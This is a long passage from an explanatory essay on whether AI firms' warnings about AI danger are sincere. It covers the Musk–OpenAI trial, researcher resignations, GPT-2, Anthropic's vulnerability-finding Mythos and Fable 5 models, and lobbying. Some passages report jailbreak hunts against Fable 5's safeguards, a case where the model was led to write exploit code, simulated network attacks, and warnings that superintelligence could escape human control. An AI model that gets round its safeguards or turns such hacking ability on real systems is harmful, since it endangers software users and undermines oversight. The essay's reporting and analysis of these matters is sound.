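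OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). OpenAI says Musk was demanding a commitment, and Brockman never gave it because he thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert the company later. The longer extracts do make Brockman look more scrupulous. He wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. But he also expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Two months earlier, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

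These entries give more reason to doubt OpenAI's promise to serve humanity and not its owners than to doubt the founders' fear of AI. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". In January 2018 he told Musk that they must try their best to stay a nonprofit to keep the moral high ground, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. The entries offer little support for the theory that the founders faked their fear, because a person can want a billion dollars and also dread extinction.

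The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit. Little emerged about what the founders really thought about extinction, because the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, according to ABC News.

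On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors' finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So no court has decided whether the founders misused his donations or broke their promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out. Musk said he would appeal.

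### Three days at OpenAI, and years of interviews

The emails come from a handful of founders, but Karen Hao got to know many more people at OpenAI, and her theory of empire draws on what staff there told her. She spent three days inside the company in 2019 and published a profile of it in *MIT Technology Review* the next year. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she recalls finding a laboratory that preached openness and collaboration but was secretive and competitive. After the profile came out, OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years. When she began her book, she found that many employees had liked the profile and wanted to talk to her.

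Hao told Big Think that she met people whose voices trembled as they talked about an AI going rogue in a couple of years and killing everyone they loved. Others were just as sure of utopia. She calls the two camps doomers and boomers. Her sample is skewed, because people who volunteer to talk to the author of a critical article probably have complaints, but one might have expected them to describe their bosses as frauds instead.

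Hao describes a culture with something like rites. In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, she and Charlie Warzel reported that Sutskever had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. These performances do not seem to have been meant for customers, but they do show how a group might sustain its members' conviction. They may also help to explain why she found staff more fervent the longer they stayed.

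When Hao asked boomers whether Altman was one of them, they said yes, but doomers told her that he was a doomer. She concludes that he tells people what they need to hear. If so, he tailors even his private remarks to his listeners, and interviewing more of his colleagues would not reveal what he thinks.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff who rallied to bring him back may have believed in the mission, but they also had a financial motive. Karen Hao says that a sale of employees' shares was about to close and depended on Altman. It would have let some of them cash out millions of dollars, and some had already committed the money to buying a house.

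Hao says OpenAI hasn't published a rebuttal of her book. Shortly before the book's release, Altman posted that some books about him were coming out and recommended two of the three, the ones he had taken part in.

### Leaving Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He added that executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press "to sound sensible - but I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

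If that is accurate, the cynical theory is backwards, and the leaders have been understating their fear. But Coxon named nobody and released no messages. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a warning. Forlini also quoted another reporter's remark that Coxon hadn't disclosed anything about the companies that wasn't already public. His evidence about his bosses is therefore hearsay, though the complaint gives little reason to doubt his own sincerity.

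Coxon was also more measured than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than him.

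Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Nairobi Law Monthly reported that he said the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people saw the post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing ahead of the share offering. Newport saw it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

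By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit as well. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). His criticism is about how OpenAI behaves, so it is poor evidence either way on whether its leaders expect extinction. It was no use as publicity for OpenAI, which relies on those reports to show that it takes care.

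### What a sacrifice can show

In his journal, Brockman questioned whether Musk really thought AGI would come before Mars and change everything. Musk wasn't going to put his own money on the line or give up on Mars, Brockman noted, and if he did believe it, "then why not?" Musk had told Brockman in 2015 that he would cover whatever part of the $1 billion nobody else provided. He gave about $38 million, at a time when his fortune exceeded $10 billion. In August 2017 he let his money manager hold back a quarterly payment of $5 million. Musk's defense is that he refused to be "a fool" who gave free funding to other people's start-up. That is a fair defense, but a donor who thought the fate of humanity was at stake might have kept giving anyway.

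Brockman also falls short by his own standard, since he ended up with about thirty times the fortune he had wondered about. This doesn't prove that either man was pretending, because people can sincerely believe that smoking kills and still smoke. But their conduct can't be used as evidence that they were sincere.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He is leaving the industry altogether. He did get an enormous audience and a round of television interviews, which some people would value, but leaving still seems an unlikely choice for a cynic motivated by money.

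An earlier case shows that the test depends on what someone expects to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would let former staff keep their shares, but he didn't know that when he refused. But leaving a company isn't always a sacrifice. Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him to build AI more safely founded a company that made them billionaires.

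A real sacrifice shows what the person who made it believes, but not what executives believe, and it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is. The frightened employees also aren't a random sample. Hao notes that when OpenAI took up AGI, most scientists looked down on the term, so the company drew on a small group who already believed in it. Someone who joined them, heard the same estimates every day and came to share them may be entirely sincere, but her agreement isn't independent confirmation, as a stranger's would be.

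Pay also influences what employees believe, though it probably doesn't push them toward terror. Employees with shares do best if AI is very powerful and their own company can be trusted with it. This makes it easy for them to believe that the danger is real and that the remedy is to keep working. The familiar argument for building powerful AI first, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Anthropic, takes this form.

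Hubinger kept his job, and so did another Anthropic safety researcher, whose post The Code reproduced. That researcher wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". The researcher had signed an open letter to that effect and stays in the hope of making extinction less likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, thinks murder is wrong and expects a rival to carry on regardless has some reason to work on safety and no reason to bomb data centers. Goedecke reports that some readers nevertheless thought such people must be lying, because anyone who really believed in the risk would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed because of the same belief, but staying is weaker evidence of it because Anthropic pays people to stay.

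A company can profit from such people without telling them what to say. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee while warning that superintelligence built without better alignment would permanently escape human control. His writing gives no reason to suspect that he meant this as advertising, but his presence on the board may reassure a nervous customer more than an advertisement could. Hubinger's post is harder to judge. A sales department would have cut the line about having no plan. It might well have kept the claims that the company's current models are low-risk and that the next ones could be powerful enough to kill everyone, because together they help sell the current models, but an honest researcher could reach the same two conclusions.

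## Withheld models and public demonstrations, checked afterwards

Outsiders can't verify how frightened Hubinger is, but anyone with access to a model can test what it does. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a model but withheld it from the public because people might misuse it. Both times, critics called the caution a publicity stunt. Enough has happened since to compare the warnings with what the models turned out to do. Demonstrations that weren't frightening, such as a 2023 Google video and OpenAI's recent mathematical proofs, can be checked the same way.

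### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage coherently for several paragraphs. The company published a small version and withheld the full one, which was about thirteen times as large. The dangers it listed were modest by today's standards: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI didn't suggest that GPT-2 could kill anyone, and the phrase "too dangerous to release" came mostly from headlines. The company called the delay an experiment and admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

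Outsiders could use the small version, read a paper with test results, and read samples from the full model. One sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI disclosed had taken ten tries. But outsiders couldn't find out whether the full model wrote propaganda well enough to worry about. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making it harder for other scientists to repeat the work.

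OpenAI got far more attention than developers of language models usually did in 2019. It announced its for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nobody has shown that the publicity led to the investment.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That same August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which took roughly $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI released the original on November 5 and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked readers to rate the credibility of the model's writing, and the full version averaged 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Withholding the full version was therefore achieving very little by then. Other researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda,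 and OpenAI's detector missed about one machine-written text in twenty.

Altman has since described the fears about GPT-2 as misplaced. He is probably right about that model, although nine months without visible misuse is weak evidence when most people had only the smaller versions and a successful fake is hard to spot. The fears look more accurate as a forecast about later models. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that is installed on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026) recalls on his blog that the project went through a period of worthless AI-written reports of security flaws and stopped paying people for finding flaws. Those reports were much like the easily produced, plausible text that OpenAI had warned about some years earlier.

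### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

Three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, signed the GPT-2 announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses them of repeating the same tactic, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

His new example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It reports that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe once such abilities spread, and said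 it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than forty other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

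Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast later that month. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who announces he has built a bomb, then offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers he picks. He also said some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify it. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

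Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival, and his comparison is unfair about the price. The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was the value of the free use it was giving partners, who would have to pay once that ran out. He is right that Anthropic picked its customers, but OpenAI does the same. It gives unrestricted access to its own models that can hack only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

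### Reasons for doubt in April

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the announcement "a marketing post". She objected that Anthropic had published neither a comparison with existing automated security tools nor a false-positive rate, which measures how often a scanner flags sound code.

The missing false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code and 100 of them contain a serious flaw. A scanner that flags 90 of the 100 but also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound sections produces 495 false alarms, so fewer than one in six of its 585 reports is right. A scanner that flags the same 90 but only one sound section in a thousand produces about ten false alarms, so nine in ten of its reports are right. Both makers could advertise that their scanner found 90 serious flaws, but programmers would have to read 585 reports from the first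 scanner and only about 100 from the second.

A security blogger looked for these numbers in the 244-page technical document that Anthropic published with the model. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the document's section on computer security contained no false-positive rate and no count of unknown flaws, and the "thousands" appeared only in the announcements.

The day after the launch, Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt "we were played". He pointed out that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by turning off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't harm the rest of the computer. He also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better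 than earlier models. Even so, he thought the demonstration proved that regulators and engineers needed to be better prepared.

The comparison with open-weight models came from AISLE, a company with its own AI security scanner. Newport reports in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that all eight existing models AISLE tested found one of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. A reader replied in a comment with a passage from AISLE's own report. The testers had given the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, which is a much easier task than starting with the whole program, as Mythos had.

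Newport also calls Mythos's gain on a standard security test, from 66.6 percent for Anthropic's previous model to 83.1 percent, solid progress and not a "nightmarish leap". But the failure rate fell by half, from about 33 percent to 17. Whether that is a leap depends on whether the remaining problems are the ones that matter, which the score doesn't show. His better point is that the earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws. Many readers thought this ability was new with Mythos.

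Some commentators suggested that Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would want it. Anthropic's pricing gives this some support. Partners who had used up their free allowance would pay five times what Anthropic charged for its Opus models. When Anthropic released a public version in June, it told subscribers they would have it for two weeks and would then have to pay extra until the company had enough capacity. But a company can ration a scarce model by charging more for it, as Anthropic did in June, without publicly warning that hackers might bring down hospitals. A shortage would have meant that Anthropic gave up less revenue by being cautious, since it had less to sell anyway. It wouldn't explain the effort the company later put into safeguards.

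### What testers and software maintainers found

Britain's government tested the model within weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

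The simulated company had nobody defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results support both Anthropic's claim of a step up in ability and Marcus's complaint that the tests were easier than real life. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed about as well on the institute's tests, so Mythos's lead was short, as Anthropic had predicted.

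Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the most impressive result. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its engineers, who fixed 22 security flaws found with Opus 4.6 and then 271 found with an early version of Mythos. (A zero-day is a flaw the developers don't yet know about.) Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the Firefox figure "an extraordinary number", though Newport had quoted him among the doubters for saying that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws Anthropic had described.

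The two positions are compatible. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said it hadn't seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The number of flaws the model found and the speed at which it found them were new. The comparison between 22 and 271 isn't a clean experiment, because Mozilla credited the custom software it had built around the model to run tests and confirm results. Some of the flaws weren't enough on their own to let an attacker in.

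Stenberg had a different experience with curl. Anthropic had offered his project access to Mythos, but the access never arrived, so someone who had it ran the scan and sent him the results on May 6. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of review, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three others were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. In a post called "Mythos finds a curl vulnerability", Stenberg wrote that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools he had used before.

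He qualified this by noting that curl was a single program and that his team had already fixed two to three hundred bugs with other AI tools, starting with the easy ones. But by late May his team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, only one of which came from the Mythos scan. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, including one serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. He didn't say who or what had found that one. Flaws like these often sit in a program for years, so the Mythos scan probably missed some that were already there. Stenberg isn't skeptical of AI in general, and he warned that any project that hadn't scanned its code with the new tools would probably find a huge number of flaws.

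Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on May 22, partly answers Khlaaf's objection with results from more than a thousand open-source projects. Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

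This is far better than the bad scanner in the example above, and it should have ended the suspicion that the thousands were mostly noise. But it doesn't answer all of Khlaaf's questions. Davi Ottenheimer, the blogger behind flyingpenguin, points out that the checked findings were only about 8 percent of the total, and calls the rest "Mythos grading Mythos". Anthropic doesn't say how it chose which findings to check first, and it still gives no comparison with older automated tools. More than a third of the checked findings were also less serious than the model had rated them.

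The tendency to exaggerate severity was still there in November, when a free Anthropic scanning service sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities. (Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses.) According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. One of the rest had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

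For many maintainers, the first harm was overwork. By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Curl was getting more than one security report a day from all sources, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover.

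Some of the exaggeration came from people outside Anthropic. In The New York Times, Thomas Friedman imagined a model that would let any criminal or small country hack major infrastructure. Later a claim spread online that an AI had broken into the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces it to a senator's remark about a controlled exercise in which the agency had used Mythos to probe its own networks. Anthropic made neither claim, but a company that announces a "stark fact" about the world's software can expect others to exaggerate in its favor.

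### Does the June release show that the danger was exaggerated?

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which Anthropic had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9 it released a public version called Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

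It seems unlikely that Anthropic finished the work in seven days. A kinder reading is that it settled for something cruder. In the June 2 post, Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. Fable 5's safeguards aren't precise. Separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and send nearly all of them, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model as soon as possible. Even if that is what happened, publishing the June 2 post a week before the launch was misleading.

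The safeguards held up fairly well against attempts to bypass them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would disable all the protections, and found none, though the British institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. Then researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. After adding another safeguard, it restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, as Fortune (2026) and *Fable's Return and Fallout* report.

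During this dispute, Anthropic made an argument similar to one its critics had used. In April, skeptics had said that cheaper models could find the flaws Mythos found. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every model the company tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of attack code. Anthropic's two positions are consistent if the safeguards stopped the dangerous requests and let through only routine ones, as the company says they did. Anthropic also says that US government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but this is its own account of their opinion, published on the day the restrictions were lifted.

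Marcus takes the release as proof that the scare was a sham. The world hadn't ended, he wrote, and Mythos was "no longer too dangerous to release". But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards, and it never gave the public the part it had called dangerous. In October it was still restricting its strongest hacking abilities to security professionals who applied for them. GPT-2 is a poor parallel because OpenAI eventually released the whole model without safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in an industry newsletter, reports the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to persuade the market it had the most powerful technology, but considers it reasonable to restrict one version and release another with safeguards.

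When no disaster follows a precaution, we can't tell from that alone whether the precaution worked or was never needed. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and when very little went wrong on January 1, many people decided the problem had been a hoax. Better evidence came from countries such as Italy, which had made much less effort and also had little trouble. For Mythos, the comparable evidence would be what happens to software that nobody repaired in advance, now that other companies sell models with similar skills. GPT-5.5 was already on public sale in June, but it has its own restrictions, so it can't show what an unguarded model would have done.

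On the evidence so far, Anthropic was right that Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at finding flaws and that most of its findings were real. But the company encouraged people to think the model was further ahead of its rivals than it was, and the model rated many of its findings as more serious than they were. No one yet knows whether a general release in April would have led to serious attacks.

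The episode still brought Anthropic weeks of headlines, a close working relationship with officials, and some of the world's largest companies as public users of its model. Marcus notes that its valuation leapt afterward. The partners gained a head start over attackers and over smaller firms that weren't invited. Some of the safeguards also suited Anthropic commercially. Fable 5 blocked attempts to copy its abilities into competing models, and at first Anthropic also had it give worse answers to people building advanced AI, without telling them. Developers were furious, and Anthropic quickly agreed to tell users when this happened.

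### Google's edited video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video of about six minutes. In it, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, and Gemini appears to watch and reply immediately. Google wrote in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that nobody had spoken to Gemini during the filming of Google's demonstration video. Google's staff had given it still images and typed prompts. In the video, someone makes the gestures for rock, paper, scissors, and Gemini seems to recognize the game without help. Google had actually shown it pictures of the three gestures together and asked what the person was doing, with the hint "it's a game". Google had published that prompt in an article for programmers released alongside the video. A Google executive replied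 that the video showed what using Gemini could look like and was meant to inspire developers.

Outsiders couldn't test the claim because Google didn't release the most capable version of Gemini until the following February. Google wanted to show that it had caught up with OpenAI, and its parent company's share price rose about 5 percent the day after the launch. Google was wrong to present a planned capability as a recording of an existing one, but the video was a good forecast. In May 2024 both OpenAI and Google showed assistants that could talk about live video, and the public could later use them.

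The video was a salvation story only in a small way, because it promised help with drawing and party games rather than an end to disease. But it shows how a company can mislead people with genuine material. Every answer in the video came from something Gemini had written, but Google changed the circumstances so that viewers would credit the model with abilities it didn't have.

### Proofs that a computer can check

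OpenAI's mathematics in the autumn of 2026 was much easier to check. On October 6 it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. On October 18 OpenAI's models proved a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The company published that proof on October 26, along with a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

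OpenAI also wrote the proofs in a form that a computer can check. For two of them it used Lean, a language in which a mathematician must spell out every step. A small program then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and anyone can run it at home. A reader who distrusts everything OpenAI says about itself can therefore still accept a theorem checked this way.

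A checker of this kind can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" accidentally includes nine and fifteen. The computer could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Human experts have to read the definitions and judge whether the result is new and whose ideas it depends on.

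A committee of five outside experts checked the Yang–Mills result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. The result solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which a foundation offers a million dollars, so headlines that credited OpenAI with solving the whole problem were wrong. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

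So even a correct demonstration can make a company look better than it should. OpenAI's announcement was right about the theorem, but a reader who knew only the announcement would have been misled about how much of the work the machine had done. OpenAI benefited from that impression while it was preparing to sell shares. The proofs are still strong evidence that its models can do original work at the highest level, and they confirm Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026.

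### What makes a demonstration checkable

| Case | What the company claimed | What outsiders could check at the time | Who gained | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, abuse and spam | A small version, a paper and selected samples | OpenAI, in attention | No strong evidence of misuse after nine months; later models did produce floods of junk text |
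| Gemini video, 2023 | Gemini can talk about what it sees as it happens | Very little, apart from prompts in a separate article | Google, in standing against OpenAI | Google had used still images and typed prompts; the ability arrived later |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | It finds serious flaws better than nearly all people, so a general release would be unsafe | A few repaired flaws | Anthropic and its partners | A real advance that rivals soon matched; most checked findings were real, but many were less serious than rated |
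| OpenAI's proofs, 2026 | Its models proved famous conjectures | The whole proof | OpenAI, in scientific reputation | The proofs are correct; the Yang–Mills announcement gave too little credit to earlier work |

The proofs did best because people can check them without OpenAI's permission. Access to Mythos was a favor that could be withdrawn. In June, an American order against foreign users shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, as Straight Arrow notes, so the public lost one of its best independent testers because of a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic. Testing is more trustworthy when the law guarantees it, or when several bodies in different countries have access.

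Companies could also publish their failures along with their successes. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2019 when it disclosed that its unicorn story had taken ten tries, which let readers discount the result. For a scanner, companies could report the number of false alarms and the results of running last year's tools on the same code with the same budget. Mozilla and Stenberg could usefully assess Mythos because they had already used other AI tools on the same programs, though neither had set out to run a controlled comparison.

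Some details have to stay secret for a while, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic handled this sensibly in April by publishing a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws it couldn't yet describe. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of that document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can compute the string again and confirm that the company had written the same words in April. The method proves only the date of the claim, so the people who maintain the software still have to decide whether the flaw was real and how bad it was.

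## Lobbying, legislation and elections

The warnings about Mythos gave Anthropic a close working relationship with officials, but that access is a weaker form of political power than winning favorable rules or government contracts. Since 2022 the AI companies have testified, lobbied, signed pledges and paid for election campaigns, so we can compare what they said with what they asked for and what they got.

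### Who pays for a rule

In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a firm can gain from a cost imposed on its whole industry if the cost hurts its competitors more. That suggests testing for regulatory capture by asking whether a rule would raise rivals' costs more than those of the company calling for it.

Suppose a law requires a $5 million audit of every new model, and each company releases one model a year. A leader with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25 percent. Exempting companies with revenue under $500 million would protect the start-up, but not the larger rivals closest to catching up with the leader. A company that has just reached $500 million would still spend 1 percent of its revenue, twenty times the leader's share.

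Regulation can also disadvantage some companies in ways other than expense. If every new model must wait six months for approval, the leader can keep selling its current model in the meantime, while a challenger may have nothing good enough to sell. A company that lets anyone download its model can't recall the copies, so a duty to shut down a dangerous model is much harder for it to meet.

A rule can raise rivals' costs and still be a good rule. Drug approval is easier for Pfizer than for a start-up, yet few people would abolish it. But when a company backs a rule that hurts it more than its rivals, that is fairly good evidence of sincerity.

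### Altman asks for a license

On May 15, 2023, Altman had dinner at the Capitol with about 60 members of the House. For two and a half hours he answered questions and typed requests into ChatGPT on a big screen. *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (New York Times) reports that he had it write a bill naming a post office after Representative Ted Lieu, one of the hosts, and a speech for the other host, Mike Johnson, to introduce it. The demonstration made ChatGPT look clever and rather charming instead of frightening, and a guest told CNN (2023) that the lawmakers were "riveted".

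The next day Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He proposed requiring a license or registration for models above some level of ability, along with testing inside and outside the company before release, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Extinction hardly came up. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

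The senators liked him. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Blumenthal calling him "night and day compared to other CEOs". Another senator asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, according to a news report carried by Newsio. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal agency for AI.

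Licensing could have served OpenAI by raising some rivals' costs more than its own, though how well would have depended on details that Altman left open. He said he didn't want to burden small companies, and a high threshold would have spared most of them. Google could have afforded a license at least as easily as OpenAI. The companies with the most to lose were Meta, which was giving its models away, and any newcomer that hoped to reach the frontier within a few years. OpenAI already had the best-known model on the market and could have kept selling it while others waited.

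But Congress never passed it, and there is little sign that OpenAI fought for it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, instead promised the White House that they would test new models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated material. These promises were voluntary, had no penalties for breaking them and covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. That October President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

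When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that badly considered rules must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Post reported that he called requiring government approval before a release "disastrous", although he had recommended a licensing agency two years earlier. By then OpenAI faced stronger competition and a Republican government that disliked regulation, and either could explain the change. Neither explanation reflects well on him, but a company using fear to get a licensing system would not have given up on it so easily.

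Johnson's career gives a rough idea of how useful access was. He co-hosted the dinner in 2023. Early in 2024, by then Speaker of the House, he met Altman to discuss AI's risks, Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US House Speaker Mike Johnson discuss AI’s risk*. In September 2026 he told reporters that the House's earlier proposals for AI legislation had been "rendered obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive".

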